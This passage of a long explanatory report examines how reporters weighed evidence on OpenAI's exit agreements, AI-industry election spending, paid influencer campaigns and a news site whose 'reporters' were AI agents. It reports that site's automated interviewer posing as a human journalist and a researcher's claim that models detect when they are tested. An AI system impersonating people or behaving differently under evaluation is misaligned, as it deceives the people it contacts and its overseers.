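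OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. This didn't quite answer the question, which was about people who refused to sign. Even without any threat, former employees may depend on the company for a long time. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho in July, who was "stressing" about vested equity he still couldn't sell, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

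### What the signatures prove

Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know" about the threat to equity. Piper wrote more cautiously that they "complicate" the executives' claim. The documents make Altman's denial harder to believe but don't disprove it, because chief executives sign long legal documents drafted by other people and may not read every clause. Still, these clauses were unusual, and there were several of them. When Vox asked how they could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't directly answer.

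The evidence against Kwon is stronger. The letter with his signature plainly told departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their equity. He could hardly have read that without understanding it, though someone may have added his signature to a standard letter. An email in which either man discussed the clause would show that he knew about it, but Piper did not report one.

She also did not report a case in which OpenAI cancelled someone's vested equity, though the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Kokotajlo believed he had given up his equity, but under the wording of the company's later memo he should have kept it.

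### Why testimony was not enough

Kokotajlo could talk about his departure because he hadn't signed the exit agreement, although he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. In the forum thread, he wrote that he had wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company. One reader reasonably but wrongly assumed he meant giving up unvested equity, which people normally lose when they quit. The reader later added a correction, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". Kokotajlo's account was honest, but readers needed the contract to understand exactly what he meant.

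Most of the others who knew the terms had signed them, and they couldn't explain their silence because even mentioning the agreement was a breach. A reporter who called ten former employees might have heard only polite refusals, with no way to tell whether they were loyal or afraid of losing money.

The leaked papers solved this problem because Piper could quote them without naming anyone. They were also harder for OpenAI to dispute than a former employee's memory, because they included a letter signed by its own executive. Within five days of stating that it had never cancelled any equity, OpenAI released most former staff from the clause. The documents were probably not the only reason, since Piper's sources described a "firestorm" among current employees, who had their own equity to worry about.

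### Checking a leak and protecting its source

A reporter who receives a leaked document first has to establish that it is genuine. Reporters usually ask how the source got it, compare it with other documents from the same organisation, and look for errors in names, dates and job titles. A second copy from someone who doesn't know the first source is stronger evidence. Piper had papers from more than one former employee, and Vox later published three versions of the exit documents.

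Piper also followed the references from one document to the next. When the former employee with a lawyer challenged OpenAI, the company cited its incorporation documents as the source of its authority. Piper read those documents, found the clauses about equity, and saw that all three signatures were Altman's. To fake this evidence, someone would have had to forge a whole set of consistent documents.

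The last check is to ask the company about the document. Altman had already confirmed that the equity provision existed, and when Vox sent its questions, Kwon apologised for the distress the documents had caused. OpenAI did not dispute that they were real. Lawyers could then help assess whether the terms were normal.

Protecting the source can be harder than checking the document, especially at a small company. Only a few people may have seen a memo, and an exit letter contains the employee's name, departure date and equity holdings. A company can also send each recipient slightly different wording, so an exact quotation reveals whose copy leaked. Reporters can remove names and metadata, paraphrase where the exact words don't matter, or hold a story until more people have seen the document. They also ask sources not to use work phones or accounts.

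None of this would have fully hidden the people whose emails Piper quoted. OpenAI had sent those emails, so it could presumably search its records for the sentences. A reporter should explain that risk and get the source's agreement before publishing.

A source's motive matters less when they provide a document than when they recall an event. The former employees who helped Piper stood to gain financially if OpenAI backed down. That would be a reason to be cautious about their account of a private conversation. Their financial interest doesn't change the text of a contract, but it may have affected which papers they shared.

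### What a leak can leave out

People who were content with how they left OpenAI had little reason to send Piper anything. The two cases with a seven-day deadline show that OpenAI sometimes set one, but not how often it did. Piper's statement that most former employees gave in under pressure is plausible, but the published documents can't confirm it.

Comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about who was still bound by the agreements, later supplied some of the missing context. One former employee, who had since worked at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote that they had signed and then sold all their equity. They had never considered that OpenAI could take the equity back, and fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI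 in 2017, when it was only a nonprofit, had no equity, so their exit agreement contained no threat to take equity back.

The same METR commenter thought other pressures did more to keep people quiet. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover anything an employee saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a ban on criticism based on public information. Companies can also punish critics informally, for instance by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their friends who still work there. If this is right, OpenAI's decision to drop the clause solved only part of the problem.

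Reporters may also have good reason to leave out some details. Instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, or details of an unfixed security flaw, could help an attacker and would seldom add much to public understanding. Trade secrets are harder to judge, since a company can call nearly anything confidential. OpenAI's exit terms were confidential too, but publishing them gave away no technology. Reporters can ask the company what specific harm a detail would cause, and withhold that detail instead of the whole story.

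### What former and current staff did next

At first, the release left it unclear who could speak. One former employee got an email lifting the non-disparagement clause, but the secrecy clause still applied, so announcing the release seemed forbidden. The former employee asked the company's human resources staff for permission and got it. OpenAI worded other emails differently, writing for example that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The METR commenter pointed out that the original contract could only be changed in writing signed by both sides, so it was uncertain whether an email had legal force.

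*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former OpenAI staff and invited anyone not bound by a non-disparagement agreement with the company to declare it. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company states that it has received no secret demand for user data. If the notice disappears, users can guess that a demand has arrived. By the paper's estimate, more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. It expressed particular concern about people who now evaluated AI systems or advised governments, and who might be unable to criticise OpenAI in public.

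The figure of 500 is close to an upper limit because it comes from a list of people who had left, not from signed agreements. Three people were removed from the list of examples after they reported never having signed. One commenter added that people in such jobs usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway, so as not to appear partisan. The list is therefore good evidence about those who declared themselves free, but weak evidence about everyone else. Reporters can still usefully ask any former employee they quote as an independent expert whether they signed such an agreement.

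On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still there. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through a critic's vested equity.
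2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most contentious, because it would sometimes protect leaks. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate internal process if one exists, and should not release confidential material unnecessarily. A company could still object that each employee would have to judge whether the process had failed. The signatories answered that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

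The letter describes no specific dangerous incident. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised the question of what the signatories had left out. It also quoted Kokotajlo's comment to the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. Readers couldn't test that judgement without knowing what he had seen. In August he made a claim that was easier to check, telling Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated OpenAI's staff working on the safety of future, more powerful systems. The magazine named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Anyone could confirm the departures, though not the reason for each one.

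### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. The newspaper had a seven-page letter about the complaint. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower payments. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

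These allegations were more serious than Piper's findings, because a company that blocks reports to a regulator may be breaking the law. But the public evidence was weaker, because Piper had published the contracts, while the Post attributed its description of the agreements to the letter and to the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn. Kohn said the SEC had responded, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

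The Post had obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The same office gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to the AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A second outlet had now read the letter, which made a misquotation less likely. But because both copies came from Grassley's office, the second one did not help establish whether the allegations were true.

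On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked for the revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. A record of those requests would be much better evidence than the whistleblowers' letter. Grassley cited the Post for the contents of that letter, although the Post had got it from him.

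Official letters can also introduce errors. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman that departing employees "would lose" their vested equity if they criticised OpenAI, but Piper had reported only that they could lose it. The lawmakers also wrote that the June open letter included a statement that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words are not in the letter, but they resemble the reason Kokotajlo had given for his own resignation.

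### A resignation from Anthropic

Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 received even more attention, but it involved no leaked documents. Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. The post had more than 115 million views when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared, though fewer people probably saw it, since one account can add several views.

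Coxon told Axios that he had quit after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He had not yet earned the equity he "gave up", in the headline's words, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity that was already his. Coxon's choice is still some evidence of sincerity, because he could have received some of the equity by waiting two months. He also kept equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and a competitor of Anthropic. Readers should know this, though a warning about the whole industry would hardly benefit OpenAI.

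His testimony about Anthropic was milder than his post. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it might cut corners later under pressure to race. He is more believable for volunteering a fact that weakens his own story, but that fact also means he was not reporting misconduct.

Coxon also said that models now know when they are being tested and that researchers see this every day. He was in a position to observe this, and others can check it against test records. He also made a claim about what "the people building AI" believe, which is too broad for one person to support after four months at Anthropic, even with his earlier time at OpenAI. Internal messages or a survey of staff would be better evidence. Axios published neither, and its article includes no response from Anthropic.

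## Election spending, undisclosed donors and funded policy staff

A company can use contracts to keep former employees quiet, but it has less control over records of political spending. US law requires many groups that spend on elections to disclose their donors and payments.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It must name its donors in regular reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and it may not coordinate with candidates. A dark money group is a nonprofit, usually a 501(c)(4), that can spend on politics without naming its donors. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must name the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

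Two rival networks spent heavily in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and wants a federal framework in place of separate state laws. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network a few months later to back candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action.

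Meta has its own groups and focuses on the states. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) described Meta's American Technology Excellence Project as a bipartisan super PAC that aims partly to counter state regulation of AI.

### From an advertisement to a donor

A reporter usually starts with an advertisement, which has to name the committee that paid for it. Many of the ads against Alex Bores, for example, came from a committee called Think Big. Bores was the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and in June 2026 he ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Transformer's online tracker lists each payment, such as the $256,692 that Think Big spent against Bores on 16 March, and links to the FEC record.

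Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found in FEC records that Think Big gets most of its money from Leading the Future, whose own reports list the Brockmans, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future transferred $10 million to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and another $10 million to its Republican counterpart, American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up the outgoings of all three committees would count that $20 million twice.

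Reporters also confuse pledges with receipts. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported, from the network's FEC filings, that it had raised $50.8 million. The network was then planning to spend $125 million. By October, Reuters could find $75 million in donations, with $50 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm and $25 million from the Brockmans. Yet Koltai's investigation for the research outlet Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), also cited FEC filings and reported that the same donors had given $125 million. The two totals can't both be right, and the larger one matches the network's early spending plan, so it probably includes money that the donors had promised but not paid.

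Meta's spending is harder to follow because spending on candidates for state office is disclosed under state rules, and a tracker built on FEC data can miss it. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, put Meta's spending at only $1.9 million up to 22 June. A reporter would need to check that figure against each state's filings before relying on it.

### Anthropic's gift and the unnamed donors

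In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that, according to a later statement by a company spokesperson, Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Bloomberg Government had run the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), a natural assumption because the group funds three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans).

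Transformer then used this restriction to work out something that Public First Action would not disclose. The argument in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* runs as follows:

1. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs.
2. If it respected the restriction, none of that was Anthropic's money.
3. Anthropic was its only publicly known donor, so at least $5.5 million came from donors whom the public could not identify.

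Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Six people had given directly to the super PACs, so their names were on record. One was Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest individual donor, the AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

One objection is that money is interchangeable. Suppose the group had $10 million from other donors and planned to spend half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic then gives $20 million for education, the group can move its own $5 million for education to elections. This doubles its election spending to $10 million, even though none of Anthropic's money reaches a super PAC.

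The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute Transformer's inference, because in the example all $10 million still comes from the other donors. The objection does undermine a different claim, that Anthropic's gift had no effect on the elections. The size of that effect depends on what Public First Action would have spent on education without the gift, which only its internal budgets could show. If the other donors gave specifically for elections, the gift may not have freed up any money.

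The second step is the weakest because outsiders can't check whether the group kept to the restriction, though it had little reason to break it. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June. Anthropic had announced only its first $20 million by then, so around $60 million should have come from other donors. The total is the group's own figure, which it doesn't have to prove because it is a nonprofit.

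Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift in July and wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Scripps News reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but it seems to have counted both gifts while using a total from before the second. If the second gift was in addition to the $80 million, Anthropic's share was closer to 40%.

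The sum Transformer calculated had also grown by the eve of the election. Koltai found in FEC filings that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. By the same reasoning, all $24.3 million came from donors other than Anthropic, and voters could not find out who most of them were.

This is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. Leading the Future, a super PAC, named its donors. It gives money to a dark money group, Build American AI, but doesn't receive money from it. Transformer found a gap on this side too, reporting that Perplexity, an AI search company that may not spend on federal elections because it is a government contractor, had given $100,000 through a technically separate entity. Transformer takes money from funders concerned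 with AI safety, but it was harder on the safety network over donor disclosure.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Google publishes an archive of the political ads on its platforms, with the name of each sponsor. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against midterm candidates and used FEC filings to trace the money behind the sponsors.

Each network paid for ads with opposite political messages. Leading the Future funds both Think Big, which promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who had fought back against Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and American Mission, which called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First Action's money supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz through one super PAC and the Democrat Colin Allred through another. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

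Leading the Future's ads also attacked Bores over immigration enforcement. They accused him of "enabling ICE", the US immigration enforcement agency, because he had worked for the data company Palantir, which had a contract with ICE. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, pointed out that Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future, and that Bores says he left Palantir over the ICE contract.

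Someone who watched the Gober ad would have had to look up two committees to learn that AI investors had paid for it. Interest groups often campaign on whatever issues move voters, and these ads were not necessarily false. The archive covers only Google's platforms, not television, text messages or letters, and it can't show whether an ad changed anyone's vote.

### Who won

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated story from the days after the election, gives the fullest comparison.

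| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won far more often, but it put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report that the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarised. The biggest loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Estimates of what the network spent on her range from just over $2 million, which counts only American Mission, to $4.8 million. The higher figure, from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees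 spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, also includes Building the Future, a new and closely linked super PAC.

Trackers can make such results look more meaningful than they are. The independent newsletter Citation Needed runs one that marks a race "goal achieved" if the industry's preferred candidate won. Its notes define the label as a record of the outcome, but a reader could easily think the money produced the result.

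In the Bores primary, Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one, but Bores, the candidate it backed, lost. Just before the result, Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him. Any support he gained was not enough for him to win.

The spending totals are also less comparable than they look. Public First's $63 million is more than twice the $24.3 million that Koltai traced from its nonprofit to the super PACs. Direct gifts, late transfers and the nonprofit's own advertising could explain the gap, but the group gave no breakdown. Earlier in the year, counts differed on which side was ahead. In late June the unsigned tracker put Leading the Future at $26.3 million and Public First at $18.9 million. A few days later Fortune (2026) cited Transformer's figures of $22 million for "pro-innovation"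 groups and nearly $28 million for "pro-safety" ones. These categories include more groups than the two networks, which may partly explain the difference.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, combined FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become.

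The figures are good evidence that the networks avoided close general elections, but they don't show why. According to UA.News, Leading the Future considered primaries the better investment because money there does more to make a candidate known and to shape their views on AI. It may also have wanted goodwill from people who were certain to be in Congress. Sledge's analysis was published five days before the vote, so it missed the last of the spending.

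National politics also explains many of the results. Democrats won widely, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler described victories by candidates who had campaigned against data centres in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, which overstates 10 wins out of 17. Some of the results did matter for AI policy. For example, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a House seat with Public First's help.

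A candidate may also win and then take positions the donor opposes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. How the people it backed vote on AI bills will be a better test of its influence than whether they won.

### How closely OpenAI is linked to Leading the Future

Journalists often treat the super PAC as OpenAI's. When its candidates did well in the March primaries, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), although the article named Brockman, not the company, as a donor.

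OpenAI rejects this. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, the company wrote that it had not donated to super PACs and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It added that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations".

The FEC records that reporters have cited are consistent with the first of these statements, since they name the Brockmans and not OpenAI. They don't show who funds Build American AI, which has also paid influencers to spread its message. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, texted Transformer in May that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* includes his messages and the denials. Leading the Future's spokesperson said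 none of its affiliated groups had ever received funding from OpenAI, and OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing funder. He could have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as the headline writer did. The Brockmans' denial doesn't rule this out, because they gave to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, so their money could have reached Leamer indirectly. His remark that the funders have a say is harder to dismiss, but it is one person's description, without an example.

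The role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is better documented. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Lehane helped create before he joined OpenAI. Obsolete quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that Leading the Future's founders had consulted Lehane, but said he had no current involvement.

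Accounts differ on what Lehane did after the launch. He told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since then, but The Information reported that he "provides informal advice", according to Lapowsky. OpenAI's June post discussed Brockman's donations but did not mention Lehane. Transformer also reported a rumour in AI policy circles that Lehane picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead the super PAC. Neither organisation denied it when asked, but that is only weak evidence that the rumour is true.

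Transformer also pointed to policy shifts in the same direction. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an AI safety bill in Illinois, after OpenAI did. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. These shifts could mean that the same people direct OpenAI and both groups, but public pressure on all three would also explain them. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 only after it had passed, when an endorsement carried little risk.

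In September Lovely argued in Obsolete that OpenAI's executives were "putting layers between the company and dirty tricks". Part of his evidence is a post by Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, who wrote that he understood Lehane could shut down the super PAC Leading the Future and asked to be corrected if he was wrong. Lovely notes that no one did, but people ignore posts for many reasons. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, the super PAC affects how lawmakers see OpenAI whether or not the company controls it.

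Brockman seems to have noticed the same problem. In an internal message obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for employees. He and his wife dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

The evidence supports calling Leading the Future a super PAC that OpenAI's president funded and its policy chief helped start, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI paid for or controls it. Build American AI's donor list, or messages between Lehane and Vlasto, could change that. Advocates sometimes ignore the distinction. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among donors who gave over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates". OpenAI denies making any such gift, and Anthropic's gifts came with a ban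 on using them for elections.

Anthropic's corporate link to its side is easier to prove because the company itself announced its $40 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network, according to Sledge. A personal gift like this can support candidates when the company's money can't, so it warrants the same treatment as Brockman's.

### Policy staff on outside salaries

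Donors can also pay for the people who advise lawmakers. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant.

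Critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also thought some remedies popular with safety groups, such as licences for powerful models, would favour the largest companies.

Defenders replied that such fellowships are common and disclosed. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, and outside organisations have paid for fellows for decades. For example, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Horizon did not hide its main funder, and the offices knew who was paying.

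In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had helped to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. This confirmed that outside funding of fellows was common, but it also raised the concern that technology companies' money, like a safety foundation's, might influence a fellow's advice.

Disclosing who funds a fellow addresses the charge of secrecy, but the fellow can still influence a bill. Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, which is not enough to show that they changed any policy. An office that asks for a specialist in AI risk may already be worried about it, and a fellow may disagree with the funder. A reporter could compare a lawmaker's positions before and after the fellow arrived, or look for the fellow's wording in a draft bill. The drafts and emails would be the best evidence, but Congress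 isn't subject to public records requests, so a reporter would need someone in the office to share them.

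## Paid influencers, fake reporters and other hidden campaigns

In a hidden campaign, the audience can't tell who is paying to persuade it. Congressional offices knew who was paying the Horizon fellows they hosted, and officials normally know whom a lobbyist represents. An open advertisement names its sponsor, as the midterm ads that Koltai traced did. Sincere advocacy isn't a hidden campaign just because someone funds it. A campaigner who takes a grant may have held the same views for years, and misleads people about the money only by concealing it.

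Some groups are open about who they are but exaggerate their public support. Build American AI, a dark money group funded by Leading the Future, boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that by early March 2026 the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that asked people to help the US AI industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. The group paid roughly a dollar a name, and the list shows that the ads worked, but not that a popular movement existed before them. Transformer also pointed to spin on the other side, where Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech" but takes money from Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

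### The offer to Taylor Lorenz

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, was offered money to promote Build American AI's message about China. She described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. In the passage that Obsolete quotes, she writes that marketing agencies offer influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. An employee of SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, told her the goal was to subtly shift public debate so that Americans would see China's progress in AI as a threat to their safety and well-being.

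The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Lorenz's report, describes two stages of the campaign. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that the country had to invest in its own technology. She labelled the post as an ad but did not name the advertiser. In the second stage, agencies supplied sample lines about China. In one, the speaker says they have just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, worries about their children's personal data and American jobs, and declares support for the US team.

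IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls this a secret campaign. Strahle's post was only partly secret, because her followers could see that someone had paid for it, but not who. The sample line about China was more deceptive, because it presented a paid message as the speaker's own discovery.

Lorenz's evidence connects the campaign to Build American AI fairly well. She received an offer herself, other influencers told her about theirs, and the agency's employee identified the client. The Insider later checked Strahle's post and found that the caption now named Build American AI as a partner.

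The source of the influencers' fees is harder to trace. Transformer found in FEC data that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. But Build American AI had spent at least that much on its sign-up ads by early March, so the fees probably came from later transfers or from undisclosed donors.

The evidence is weakest on why the sponsor's name was left out. Strahle may have forgotten it, SM4 may have told her to omit it, or Build American AI may have asked for the omission. The written brief SM4 received from its client would probably settle the question.

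An OpenAI spokesperson told Lorenz that the company had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". The denial of other support is hard to reconcile with the founders' consultations with Chris Lehane, unless he advised them in a personal capacity. Palantir also denied funding either group.

### A reporter called Michael Chen

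In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asking for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen claimed to write for the news site The Wire by Acutus. He gave the article's full title in advance, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which publishes its investigations in its newsletter, Model Republic.

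In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston first ran the email and the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed the email and 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, so Johnston looked for better evidence and found it in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. The code included a button for generating a draft, a box for questions for "the AI interviewer" to ask, and a place where an automated "reporter agent" would deliver its interviews.

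The site had also left its editing records open to the public. If the site had human editors, they typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems the software had flagged in an article, and published it 10 seconds later. They published 42 of the 94 articles even though the software had rated them overall as needing revision.

Real people answered these emails, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, who wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists". Another article attacked John Sherman, a former broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety. The site named his video production firm's clients and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Sending that question to someone's clients can do harm even if hardly anyone reads the article.

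Johnston then tried to work out who was behind the site. Part of his reasoning depends on Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Its co-founder, Zac Moffatt, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

| Link | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Chen" to the site's AI software | Code for an automated interviewer; an email that offers only written questions | Whether a person checked the emails |
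| The site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or reposted two of the four posts on X that linked to the site; articles favoured Novus clients and quoted Hynes | Whether Novus ran the site or only used it |
| Novus to Targeted Victory | Novus lists the firm as a client | What work Novus did for it |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Moffatt's role in both | Whether Leading the Future knew of the site or paid for any article |

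The evidence about the software is strong, and the case against Novus is reasonable. For example, the site published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, ten days before Donald Trump signed a law to reform them. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group and a Novus client, had lobbied for the law. The article didn't quote PhRMA, but the site's internal records listed "PhRMA statements" as a source.

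The evidence connecting Novus to Targeted Victory is the weakest. A client list shows a business relationship but not its purpose, and Targeted Victory has many clients besides Leading the Future. Only about 14 of the site's articles, roughly 15%, were about AI. Others promoted cryptocurrency, natural gas and Republican Senate candidates. This suggests that a PR firm used the site to serve several clients, but it doesn't show that Leading the Future was one of them.

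Leading the Future then wrote on X that it had not known about the platform and did not use it, and that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended the vendor's engagement. If this is accurate, a firm that worked for Leading the Future did use the site, which Johnston had inferred only from a client list. But the statement, as Obsolete quotes it, doesn't identify the vendor or the articles it ordered, and outsiders can't check what Leading the Future knew.

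Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) accepted that the denial might be true and argued that layers of PR firms and political groups let funders claim ignorance when one layer causes trouble. In August the AI-generated site was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article.

Some accounts were more certain than the evidence allowed. Johnston's headline said "OpenAI’s super PAC appears to be funding it", but his text was more careful, with phrases such as "if I'm right". Landymore called the links "circumstantial" in the text of *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, but not in the headline. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* went further and treated OpenAI as the likely backer. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI, was one of the site's targets.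 In September Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI "paying a contractor", but his article reports no such payment, and the later statement came from Leading the Future.

### Two accounts on opposite sides

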